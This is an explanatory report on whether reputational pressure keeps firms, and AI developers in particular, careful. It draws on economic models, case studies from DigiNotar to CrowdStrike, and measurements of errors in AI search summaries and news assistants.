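**Customers can leave.** The formula requires a high profit margin, which a firm can get by making it hard for customers to leave. But that firm then has little to fear from disappointing them. Selling many products can give a firm more to lose. Klein and Leffler argue that a diversified firm puts its whole range at risk with each product, as long as customers who receive one bad product stop buying the others too. An AI failure could therefore be expensive for a company that also sells search advertising or office software, but only if users of those other products react.

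**The firm values its future business.** Klein and Leffler show that the fear of losing its reputation can't keep a firm honest if everyone knows when it will close. In its last period the firm has no future sales to protect, so it cheats, and customers who expect this will pay only for the lowest quality. Being honest in the period before that therefore earns the firm nothing later, so it cheats then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. This does not happen if nobody knows the closing date. But a firm close to bankruptcy has less reason to be careful, because it will probably lose its future business anyway.

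**The people harmed are the firm's customers.** Customers leave a firm mostly because of what it does to them. Someone whose voice a fraudster copies with an AI tool may never have bought anything from the tool's maker, so they can't stop buying from it.

### Why some reputations make firms careful and others make them careless

Most firms fall between the two cases in the simple formula, a good reputation or none, and where they fall affects how hard they try. *Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2013) models a firm whose quality depends on its past investment and whose reputation is customers' belief that its quality is high. The firm invests if the cost is less than the chance that investing will change its quality, multiplied by the value of being a high-quality firm instead of a low-quality one.

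That value depends on how customers learn, as Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn explain in a January 2010 working paper. Sometimes customers learn from bad news that only a low-quality firm produces, such as exploding batteries. A firm with an excellent reputation then has the most to lose, so it works hardest. A firm with a poor reputation stops investing because customers expect it to stop and would give it little credit for trying, so its reputation never recovers. Customers' expectations partly determine how low a firm's reputation must fall before it gives up.

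If customers instead learn from good news, such as a successful drug trial, firms with poor reputations work hard because one breakthrough could greatly improve their standing, while firms with excellent reputations make little effort.

People probably learn about AI capability mostly through good news and about AI safety mostly through bad news. A company can demonstrate a model that solves a hard problem, but nobody hears about the accident that a month of testing prevented. If so, a company with a good safety record should have the most reason to protect it, and a company already seen as reckless should have the least. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn mention evidence from eBay that fits this pattern, where sellers who receive negative feedback become more likely to receive more of it and to quit.

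How careful we should expect a well-regarded firm to be depends on whether one failure proves that it is careless. Usually it does not, because careful firms have accidents too, so long-standing trust tends to survive a first failure. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn similarly find that when news is imperfect, the immediate reward for quality is largest for firms with middling reputations, and firms with the best reputations have reason to slacken. A failure that would badly hurt a company with a merely good reputation does less harm to one with a nearly perfect reputation.

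Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, found that this slackening eventually uses up the reputation. An example in the working version (Cripps et al., 2003) has a long-lived player who meets a series of partners, much as a firm meets a series of customers. In those terms, the firm earns 2 by serving a trusting customer honestly, 3 by cheating one, and 1 by cheating a customer who is on guard. If customers meet the firm just once and know that it cares only about profit, they stay on guard, and it earns 1. If they think it might be the kind of firm that is always honest, a patient firm can earn close to 2 on average by acting like one.

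The fear of losing its reputation has less effect on a firm once customers are nearly certain of its honesty, if they see only imperfect signs of what it does. One more bad sign then hardly changes their minds, so the firm can cut a corner with little harm to its reputation, and from time to time it does. Each lapse reveals very little, but over a long enough period the evidence adds up and customers learn what kind of firm it is. If customers could see every action, a single lapse would give the firm away, and it could keep its reputation permanently by never lapsing.

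A result by Cripps and colleagues about the very long run suggests that a lasting reputation needs some source of fresh doubt about what the firm is like. AI companies often release new models, which create such doubt and may keep the companies from coasting on an old reputation. But careful firms do not always gain from this scrutiny. Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki have shown that the wish to look good can lead an honest expert to give customers worse service.

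### Models of AI developers and their users

Three recent papers use evolutionary game theory to model AI developers and users directly. In these models, members of a population tend to copy the strategies that earn the most, and researchers track which strategies spread. Several researchers worked on all three, so the papers' agreement is not independent confirmation.

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as checking less often, which is narrower than being willing to depend on someone. In its main example, a user and a developer interact for ten rounds. The developer earns 4 each round the user adopts its system, and making the system safe costs it 0.5 a round. The user gains 4 from a safe system and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. If the user checks every round and leaves after one bad experience, a safe developer earns 35 in total and an unsafe one at most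 4. If the user never checks, an unsafe developer earns 40, less any fines, so being safe is more profitable only if the fines exceed the cost of safety.

The outcome therefore depends heavily on the cost of checking. With a fine of only 0.1 a round, the simulated developers all became safe when checking cost little. When a check cost 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles. Users checked less once developers behaved well, developers then became less safe, and users went back to checking more. When a check cost 1, users stopped checking, developers became unsafe, and most users then gave up on AI. Bashir and colleagues conclude that lasting safety with wide adoption needs both a low cost of checking and fines larger than the cost of being safe.

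Most people cannot check an AI system themselves, so they depend on others who can. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues model users who can follow either a good news source, which costs money and is usually right about whether a developer is safe, or a free one that is no better than chance. Even without regulators or fines, developers often chose safety when the good source was right 90% of the time, provided that safety cost them less than about 0.25 for every 0.4 they earned from a user. Here too, success weakened the pressure to be safe, because users stopped paying for good reporting once most products were safe.

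The outcome also depended on the starting point. In one set-up, a population that began with half its developers safe kept cycling, while one that began with 45% safe collapsed until every developer was unsafe and no user adopted AI. Of more than a million starting points, 38.6% ended in that collapse. The collapse was not permanent in a version with small populations whose members sometimes tried a new strategy at random. If the model is roughly right, an industry's early habits could matter a great deal, but nobody knows which starting point resembles the AI industry.

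Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, had language models play a user, a developer and a regulator. The results depended on which model played. When users could base their trust on the regulator's reputation, copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved towards trust and safe development in the one-off game, while copies of Mistral Large mostly withheld trust. Neither model reliably matched the predictions of evolutionary game theory. The games are better evidence about these two models than about how people or companies would behave.

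None of the three papers estimated its payoffs from the accounts of real AI companies, so thresholds such as 0.25 or 38.6% do not apply directly to the industry. The models are more useful for showing how the factors interact, especially how good behaviour can lead people to stop checking. Their assumptions also mostly make it easier for reputation to work. In *Trust or Check?* a user who checks always finds out whether the system is safe, and in the media model one report in ten is wrong. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues also count only harm to the user and leave out biased reporting. A user who asks an AI system about a contract or a symptom may check the answer and still miss the mistake, so such cases are probably closer to the collapses in these models than to the successes.

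## What happened to earlier information services that lost their users' trust?

A firm can lose its customers' trust without losing the customers, although economic models usually assume it loses both. The credit rating agencies, Facebook and the security company CrowdStrike all had serious public failures, yet within a few years each had more revenue than before. Other firms did collapse. DigiNotar, a Dutch company that vouched for the identity of websites, went bankrupt 23 days after the public learned of its security failure, and the auditor Arthur Andersen collapsed within a year of its scandal.

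### DigiNotar and the browser makers

When someone opens a bank's website, the browser checks that the site belongs to the bank. It looks for a certificate, a file in which a company called a certificate authority vouches for the site's identity. The site's owner buys the certificate, and the browser accepts it if the authority is on a list kept by the browser's maker. Otherwise the visitor sees a full-page warning.

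Few users have heard of certificate authorities, and even the site owners who pay them have little reason to choose a careful one. Any authority that browsers trust can issue a certificate for any website, so a bank that buys from a careful authority is still exposed to a false certificate from a careless one.

VASCO, an American security company, bought DigiNotar in January 2011 for €10 million, or $12.9 million (Lamandé, 2011, *VASCO Data Security Announces the Acquisition of DigiNotar B.V*). *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report for the Dutch government, reconstructs the attack that followed. An intruder entered DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June, reached the servers that issued certificates on 1 July and created the first false certificate on 10 July. The investigators identified 531 false certificates and could not rule out more. One of them let an attacker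 pose as any Google site, and in August someone used it to intercept the traffic of Google users in Iran. The investigators counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them Iranian, though this is only a rough guide to the number of people.

DigiNotar's staff discovered false certificates on 19 July, when they repaired an automatic test that had stopped working. They cancelled the ones they found and hired a security firm, and by the end of the month they thought the problem was over. They did not tell the browser makers. On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted a warning he had seen in Google's Chrome browser, which, unlike most other browsers, made an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites.

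Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, removed DigiNotar from its list of trusted certificate issuers within days. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives three reasons: DigiNotar had kept quiet for six weeks about false certificates, some of them for Mozilla's own site; nobody could tell how many existed; and attackers were already using them.

DigiNotar's owner, VASCO, initially told investors in *DigiNotar reports security incident* (30 August 2011) that the impact would be "minimal", because web certificates had brought in less than €100,000 in the first half of the year. At that rate, the certificate business earned less than 70 euro cents a year for each internet address affected by the attack. The risk of losing so little income gave DigiNotar little reason to protect people in Iran.

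VASCO also told investors that the attack had not affected DigiNotar's larger business of issuing certificates for the Dutch government, but the intruder had controlled the server that issued those certificates too. The government had asked Mozilla not to block them, but it withdrew the request after an audit and put its own director in charge of DigiNotar on 3 September. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September. VASCO (2011) estimated its own loss at $3.3 million to $4.8 million, before any legal claims.

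The victims in Iran were not DigiNotar's customers. Its customers, such as Dutch lawyers and ministries, had to leave because browser makers responded to the harm by having browsers warn visitors away from sites that still relied on DigiNotar.

### Honesty, size and broken promises

Comodo, a much larger authority, had suffered a similar attack a few months earlier. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found that the intruder had left the same signature in both companies' systems. Comodo reported the false certificates to Mozilla immediately, and Mozilla blocked them and kept Comodo on its list. *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also lists DigiNotar's silence first among its criticisms.

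But Comodo may also have been too large to remove. In the early 2010s three companies, Symantec, GoDaddy and Comodo, had issued about three quarters of the certificates on the public web. Abruptly removing any one of them would have triggered warnings on a large part of the web.

Symantec, a very large certificate authority, had to give up its certificate business after losing the browser makers' confidence, though its size gained it time and a good price. In January 2017 a public post drew attention to some questionable Symantec certificates, and an investigation then found that Symantec had let other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight and had known for some time about security problems at those organisations. Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out how Chrome would stop trusting the certificates in two steps, in April and October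 2018, which gave site owners more than a year to find replacements. Symantec sold the business to a rival, DigiCert, for $950 million and a 30% stake in the buyer, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Sells Certificates Business for $950m*.

Entrust, one of the oldest certificate authorities, lost the trust of Google and Mozilla in 2024 without any attack like the one in Iran. *Entrust in Trouble* (Ristić, 2024) describes mostly small technical faults that automatic checks could have prevented, followed by promises that Entrust did not keep. On 27 June, Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cited six years of compliance failures and announced that Chrome would reject new Entrust certificates from November. A month later, *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS* (Wilson, 2024) announced a similar step. Entrust had offered an improvement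 plan, but Wilson judged its commitments "not meaningfully different" from those it had made in 2020 and then broken.

Existing certificates worked until they expired, so customers could switch at renewal. In January 2025 Sectigo (2025), a rival authority, announced that it had bought Entrust's public certificate business for an undisclosed price. Entrust kept its other businesses. That year Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) reported the same step against two more authorities, Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary.

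Browser makers have the knowledge to judge a certificate authority and the power to cut it off from its market. They can read the incident reports that authorities must publish, and they notice when a company repeats a mistake. One software update applies their decision to every user. Website owners can switch easily because another authority will sell them an equivalent certificate. Browser makers also have their own reason to act. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025), a commentary from within the industry, argues that a browser's credibility suffers when an authority it accepts behaves badly.

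This power has drawbacks. One reader of Mozilla's announcement objected that Mozilla was acting as judge, jury and executioner, and that DigiNotar's innocent customers would suffer. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla replied that no company has a right to be on the list and that keeping DigiNotar there would have put far more people at risk. He added that users who disagreed could choose another browser. The objection is stronger against Google, which runs a certificate authority itself and so passes judgement on its competitors.

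### Arthur Andersen: reputation or indictment?

Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world when Enron, an energy company whose accounts it audited, went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron had hidden large debts. On 10 January 2002 Andersen admitted that its staff had destroyed documents about Enron. The US Justice Department announced the firm's indictment for obstruction of justice on 14 March, and a jury convicted it in June. Andersen stopped auditing public companies at the end of August, after 90 years in business according to a case study from Auburn University.

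The order of events at Andersen gives some reason to doubt that reputation disciplines firms, though many people cite the firm as proof that it does. In June 2001 Andersen paid a $7 million penalty over its audits of Waste Management, a refuse company that had overstated its profits by more than $1 billion. The next year it still had 2,311 corporate clients in the United States. Mises Institute's *The Demise of Arthur Andersen*, written in the spring of 2002, reports that at least 143 of them, or about 6%, had left. By then Andersen was already laying off 7,000 of its 26,000 employees.

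Other research on when clients left supports this. The accounting researcher Jan Barton found that about 95% of the clients in a large sample stayed until after the indictment. Those that left sooner tended to be companies that analysts and the press followed closely, as one would expect if they worried about how investors saw their auditor. *An Examination of Auditor Choice using Evidence from Andersen's Demise* notes that some clients dismissed Andersen before finding a replacement, while many others waited until its audit practice shut down.

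The evidence from share prices is more mixed. If investors lost trust in accounts that Andersen had audited, its clients' shares should have fallen when it admitted destroying documents. Paul Chaney and Kirk Philipich found such a fall over the three days from 10 January. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt study ties public perception of auditor reputation to companies' market value* (2002) puts the loss at $37.1 million. This must be an average per company, since a total of that size would be negligible across the 284 large companies in the study.

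Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008), in *The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal*, re-examined the result and challenged that interpretation. A study of this kind also captures the effect of any other news that affected the same companies on the same days, and many of Andersen's clients were in the troubled energy industry. The evidence from the indictment is firmer. Krishnamurthy, Zhou and Zhou (2006), in *Auditor Reputation, Auditor Independence, and the Stock-Market Impact of Andersen's Indictment*, found that clients' shares fell on news of the indictment, and fell further where the fees a client paid gave investors reason to doubt Andersen's independence.

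The indictment probably explains most of the departures. American regulators do not accept audits from a firm with a criminal conviction, so a client that stayed risked having no auditor for its next accounts. Each departure also made Andersen less likely to survive, which gave the remaining clients another reason to leave. Reputation still played a part, because the misconduct that led to the charge had already damaged Andersen's, and a firm with stronger support might have found a buyer or negotiated a settlement. But on this evidence, the damage to its reputation alone would have shrunk Andersen slowly, rather than ending it within months as the prosecution did.

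The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge's jury instructions were flawed, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm.

### Credit rating agencies after 2008

Three companies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, issue nearly all the world's credit ratings. Until the early 1970s, investors paid for ratings by subscription. The agencies then began to charge the issuers, the companies and governments that borrow by selling bonds, partly because investors could easily share ratings with others who hadn't paid. An issuer wants a high rating and can go to another agency. A paper on reform from the think tank Demos quotes Senator Charles Schumer, who compared this arrangement to "allowing students to pay for their grades".

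Regulation gave issuers a second reason to buy ratings. From 1975 American regulators used approved agencies' ratings to decide how much capital brokers had to hold, and later rules used ratings to limit which bonds money-market funds and other investors could own. Issuers therefore needed a rating whether or not anyone believed it. *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (Partnoy, 1999) argued that the agencies survived by selling this access, which it called a regulatory licence, and that the information in their ratings was worth little.

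According to the official American inquiry into the financial crisis, Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top grade in 2006. Investors who had relied on the grades lost heavily. S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle government claims over its ratings, and Moody's paid $864 million in 2017.

Neither lost its place. Moody's revenue fell from $2.26 billion in 2007 to $1.76 billion in 2008, mostly because issuers stopped selling new mortgage securities, and it passed its old level in 2011. The three agencies still have about 95% of the market. In 2010 Congress told regulators to remove ratings from their rules, which would have hurt the agencies badly if Partnoy's explanation were complete. But many private investment funds also use the big agencies' grades to set their limits, and a new agency has no long record, so investors who no longer trusted the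 big agencies still relied on them.

The agencies had argued before the crisis that they would never inflate ratings because their reputation was at stake. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) tested this argument with a formal model in *Rating the raters* and found that reputation keeps an agency honest only if enough of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. If complex products bring in most of its income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and it always inflates ratings once its reputation is good enough. Investors believe a well-regarded agency, so its inflated ratings are worth the most to issuers. By 2006, complex products brought in more than 40% of Moody's revenue.

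Their remedy is a "platform-pays" system, in which the issuer pays a central body that chooses the agency, so an agency could no longer win business by offering a better grade. Cole and Cooley, in *Rating Agencies*, defend the issuer-pays system. In their model, reputation keeps ratings sound even when issuers pay, although issuers can still skew the published ratings by hiding those they dislike. They put more of the blame on regulators' reliance on ratings.

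Ratings from Moody's and S&P got worse as Fitch gained market share, according to *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011). The two older agencies gave higher grades, and those grades corresponded less closely to the interest rates that investors demanded and became less useful for predicting which borrowers would default. This fits the formula for reputation, because competition reduces the profit an agency has to protect. Competition also lets customers switch agencies, and when those customers are issuers, they can reward the most generous one.

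Economists still dispute the finding, because Fitch may have grown faster in industries where ratings would have risen anyway. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. For government debt, Alsakka reports in *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* that Moody's and S&P gave higher grades after Fitch gained share, but lower ones after the smaller agency DBRS did. Stronger regulation weakened any tendency to inflate grades to win business. These studies give little reason to expect that competition alone will make ratings more accurate.

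### Facebook after Cambridge Analytica

In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained the personal data of millions of Facebook users. The data came from a personality quiz app that about 270,000 people had installed. Facebook at the time let such apps collect data about users' friends too, so the quiz may have collected data on as many as 87 million people, most of whom had never seen it. Facebook had learned in December 2015 that Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data, but had not told the people affected.

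The share of American Facebook users who thought the company was committed to protecting their privacy fell from 79% in 2017 to 28% in April 2018, according to surveys by the Ponemon Institute, a privacy research firm. In a Pew Research Center survey that summer, about a quarter of adult American users said they had deleted the app from their phones in the past year.

Facebook's business barely suffered. Its shares lost about 18% in the first ten days and had recovered by mid-May. Daily users rose from 1.40 billion at the end of 2017 to 1.52 billion a year later, although the number in Europe dipped by a few million. Revenue grew by 37% in 2018. When news broke in July 2019 that the US Federal Trade Commission would fine Facebook $5 billion, its shares rose.

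People stayed on Facebook without having forgiven the company, because leaving a social network means giving up contact with everyone who remains, and no rival can offer the same friends. Economists call this kind of obstacle lock-in. In an experiment in late 2018, Hunt Allcott and colleagues asked American users how much money they would need to stay off Facebook for four weeks, and the median answer was about $100. Many people who did leave moved to Instagram, which Facebook owned. Facebook's paying customers were advertisers, who had no complaint as long as the users stayed.

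### CrowdStrike after the outage of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells software that watches its clients' computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion. The failure was visible worldwide, and CrowdStrike admitted responsibility the same day.

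CrowdStrike's shares lost more than a third of their value in about two weeks, but its customers mostly stayed. The chief executive reported stable customer retention in the *CRWD Q3 2025 Earnings Call*, which covered the quarter to October 2024, and said that annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of the company's subscriptions, had grown more than 27%. The damage appeared in new business, as CrowdStrike added about $153 million of recurring revenue in that quarter, down from $223 million a year earlier.

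Even that loss was temporary. CrowdStrike added $265.3 million in the same quarter of 2025, and in the quarter to July 2026 it reported a record $333 million and rising retention. By then clients were buying protection against AI-assisted attacks, so the figures also reflect a growing market.

Customers stayed partly because of lock-in. A large company may run CrowdStrike's software on tens of thousands of machines under a contract lasting several years, and replacing it risks a gap in the company's defences. CrowdStrike also gave customers extra products free for a time, began to release updates in stages, and let customers control when they arrived. Staying may also have been reasonable. The accident showed that CrowdStrike tested its updates badly, but it gave little reason to think that the software missed attacks or that the company was dishonest. Long-standing customers often forgive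 a first failure, as one would expect if they weigh it against years of good service.

CrowdStrike paid for only a small part of the damage. Delta Air Lines, which cancelled about 7,000 flights, estimated its costs at $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyers argued that the contract limited its liability to less than $10 million.

### Why some firms fell and others did not

The table scores each case on the five conditions that must hold for reputation to keep a firm careful. The scores for future business are the least certain because outsiders can only guess what a firm's managers care about.

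| Case | Failure seen | Traced to the firm | Customers could leave | Firm valued its future business | Those harmed were those who paid | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | After six weeks | Yes | Yes | Little at stake in web certificates | No | Bankrupt |
| Entrust, 2024 | Yes, by experts | Yes | Yes | Partly | No known victims | Sold the business |
| Arthur Andersen, 2002 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, investors | Closed |
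| Rating agencies, 2008 | Late | Yes | Hardly | Partly | No, investors | Kept their place |
| Facebook, 2018 | After two years | Yes | Hardly | Yes | No, advertisers paid | Kept growing |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | At once | Yes | Slowly | Yes | Mostly | Lost some new business for a time |

The three firms that fell, DigiNotar, Entrust and Andersen, all had customers who could easily go elsewhere. In each case, a few people with expert knowledge or legal authority gave those customers a pressing reason to leave. Browser makers did this to DigiNotar and Entrust, and prosecutors did it to Andersen. The visibility of the failure does not explain which firms fell, since CrowdStrike survived one that millions of people saw, while Entrust fell after one that only specialists followed. Whether the victims were paying customers also matters little, since they were not in the cases of DigiNotar and Andersen.

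The rating agencies also had a possible gatekeeper in the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which could have withdrawn its approval from one of them. But its own rules relied on their ratings, and there were few others to take over the work. A gatekeeper can realistically remove a supplier only if customers have alternatives, as site owners did when Chrome dropped Entrust. The two explanations therefore tend to occur together, and six famous cases are too few to separate them. Comodo's case suggests that easy switching is not enough by itself. Its customers could have moved as easily as DigiNotar's, but they had no need to because the browser makers kept Comodo on their lists.

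Users of AI chatbots can also switch easily. But most of them reach a chatbot through the company's own app or website, where no intermediary like a browser maker reviews the company's record for them.

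## How can one AI deployment damage a service that people already trusted?

DigiNotar and CrowdStrike failed at the jobs their customers had hired them to do, but a firm can also put an established reputation at risk by adding something new to a service that works well. In May 2024 Google began placing AI Overviews, which are AI-generated summaries, above the ordinary search results in the United States. Within two weeks people were sharing screenshots of an overview that gave a serious answer to the question of how many rocks a person should eat.

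An AI feature could damage trust in an established service in several steps. The service adds the feature, and users extend their existing trust to it. The feature makes errors that read as smoothly as correct answers, and it can repeat them to everyone who asks. When people discover an error, they blame the service or a source the feature quoted, and trust it less. There is good evidence for the early steps and very little for the last one.

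### Why users extend their trust to the new feature

Google expected AI Overviews to reach hundreds of millions of searchers within a week of launch and more than a billion by the end of 2024, according to Search Engine Land's *Google rolls out AI Overviews in US with more countries coming soon*. These people had not chosen to use an AI, and many may not realise that a machine wrote the text, as Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) point out in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. Searchers who don't know this have no reason to reconsider their trust in the page.

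AI overviews normally cite web pages as evidence, and readers presumably take a link to a hospital's website as a sign that the hospital agrees with the summary. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes a large experiment in which links and citations made people trust AI search results significantly more, even when the links were wrong or the AI had invented them.

In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), users very rarely clicked on the pages that an AI overview cited. They clicked on a search result in 8% of their visits to results pages with an overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. These figures come from observing people's browsing, and overviews may appear mostly for questions that need no further reading. In a randomised field experiment cited by Xu and colleagues, which avoids this problem, overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results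 by 38%.

Trust in a company does not automatically carry over to everything it makes. In a 2025 survey of six countries, summarised by the Social Science Research Council, 29% of people said they trusted ChatGPT and 18% trusted Gemini, Google's assistant. Fewer people may have known Gemini, but the gap suggests that Google's name alone does not earn an AI product much trust. Putting the AI on a page people already use every day may earn it more.

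### Three deployments that went wrong

The advice to eat rocks came from a satirical article. According to Google's *AI Overviews*, a blog post from the end of May 2024, almost nobody had asked the question before and hardly any web pages discuss it seriously. A geological software company had republished the satire on its website, and the overview summarised it. Other overviews drew on jokes from discussion forums, such as using glue to keep cheese on a pizza. A reader given a list of links could have recognised the joke from the site's name and the article's tone, which the summary left out.

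Google said many of the worst screenshots, such as those about smoking while pregnant, were fakes. It made more than a dozen changes, including better detection of nonsensical questions and less use of satire and forum posts. It also reported finding violations of its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an overview. Those policies cover harmful or obscene content, so the figure doesn't measure how often overviews were wrong. The only accuracy result in Google's post was that overviews did about as well in its tests as featured snippets, the short extracts Search had shown for years.

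Errors made by Apple's AI appeared under other organisations' names. Its newest iPhones could use AI to shorten app notifications, and in December 2024 some BBC readers saw a false alert that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of the American insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The alert carried the BBC's logo and seemed to come from its app. Willison (2024) noted that the same feature had reduced a *New York Times* headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister to "Netanyahu arrested". Another alert with the BBC logo named Luke Littler as the winner of a darts final that had not yet been played, according to Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025).

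The BBC complained in December 2024. Apple replied in January by promising to make it clearer that AI had written the summaries, but critics thought this was inadequate. In mid-January, Apple switched off the summaries for news and entertainment apps and began showing those for other apps in italics. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* called this a rare U-turn. The feature was optional and needed a new phone, so it must have reached far fewer people than AI Overviews.

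Deloitte, one of the world's largest accounting and consulting firms, used AI where its client could not see it. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had hired the firm to review the system that penalises job seekers who do not meet the conditions for their benefits, and Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025. Letters that the department later released show that in August a journalist passed on a welfare academic's concerns. The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that they did not exist. It also gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney and cited it in support of a design principle, even though, according to the journalist, the article's argument contradicted that principle. Paoli (2025) reported in *Fortune* that the report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

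Deloitte told Australia's finance department that it had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department replied that Deloitte's staff had apologised to it for the errors without ever naming AI as the cause. It asked Deloitte to return the final payment of A$97,587.11, about a fifth of the price, which Paoli put at US$290,000. Deloitte agreed to a partial refund in October 2025. That month, its Australian chief executive acknowledged "the position of trust that we hold" in a letter of apology (Deloitte, 2025).

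Deloitte maintained that the errors did not affect its findings. But few readers could judge whether the firm had analysed the government's computer system correctly, while anyone could check whether a cited book existed. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations wrote that the bad references could undermine the credibility of the whole analysis. The department published a corrected report in October and another on 3 February 2026, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

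### Who gets the blame

A reader who believed the alert about Mangione and later learned it was false could easily have blamed the BBC. In a BBC survey, 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. The survey also found that people hold both the AI provider and the news brand responsible. It appears in the foreword to *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Respondents were predicting their reaction to an imagined error, as in Slovic's survey on nuclear power, and may react less strongly to a real one. The BBC also has an interest in showing that AI firms harm news organisations. Still, if the answers are roughly right, a news organisation can lose trust through an error it did not make, and the AI firm suffers only part of the damage from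 its own failure.

The study measured how often AI assistants give news organisations cause to worry. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. They judged 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added its own opinions to the broadcaster's reporting.

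Of these answers, 45% had at least one significant problem, and 81% had a problem of some kind. Sourcing was the most common fault, with significant problems in 31% of answers, compared with 20% for accuracy and 14% for context. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing, while the other three had them in 30% to 37%. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with the quotation.

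The assistants also declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes extra questions individual broadcasters added. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a comedy segment from the station as serious reporting. The rock overview had contained the same kind of mistake a year earlier, but this answer named a trusted broadcaster as its source.

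The broadcasters had a stake in the results, and their journalists judged the answers. They also told the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may have led to more sourcing problems than ordinary users see. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later, although the two rounds used different versions of the assistants.

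German courts have also begun to hold the company that runs an AI responsible for what it says. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop spreading false statements from an AI Overview (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). The overview had said that a publishing house ran subscription scams under changing names. German law had protected search engines from direct liability for the pages they list, but the court held that an overview is Google's own content (The Decoder, 2026). It also rejected Google's argument that people can check the answers themselves. The figures on clicks support the court on this point. Google said it would appeal, Security Management reported. *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) reports that by late October, two German courts were treating AI answers as the platform's own speech.

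### How accurate AI answers in search are now

AI Overviews now give the right answer to about nine in ten short factual questions, but they do much worse on detailed medical ones. Researchers have measured both whether the answers are right and whether the cited pages support them, and an answer can pass either test without passing the other.

Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, describes a test for the *New York Times* by Oumi, which offers tools for building AI models and used one of its own to check the citations. The test used SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of difficult factual questions with known answers. Google objected that the questions are unlike real searches and that some of the listed answers are wrong. Xu and colleagues instead ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026, split the resulting overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each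 with the cited pages. In September, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, submitted 3,611 health questions and had a language model grade the overviews against checklists written by physicians.

| Questions | How often the answer was right | Claims that the cited pages supported |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions, early 2026 | 91% of overviews | 67% |
| Trending searches, March and April 2026 | Not measured | 89% |
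| Detailed health questions, September 2026 | 54% of the points for accuracy | 57% |

The rows differ partly because the health questions had a median length of 31 words and often needed several pieces of advice, while many trending searches are simple. An unsupported claim may also be true. In the trending searches, 11% of claims lacked support. Of all claims in those searches, 4.1% conflicted with a cited page, and for another 7.0% the researchers found nothing on the subject in the text they could retrieve.

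The health overviews did worst on completeness, earning only 21.6% of the points because they left out most of what physicians wanted patients to know. For some questions, physicians had identified in advance a false or dangerous claim that an answer should avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions contained it. Overviews cited no source for 17.6% of high-risk questions, compared with 6.4% of low-risk ones.

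Oumi compared overviews on the same 158 questions in late 2025 and early 2026, before and after Google moved to a newer model. Wrong answers fell from 11% to 6%, but the share of overviews that were right and contained at least one unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. A user who clicked a link to check a correct answer would therefore have been less likely to find everything confirmed there.

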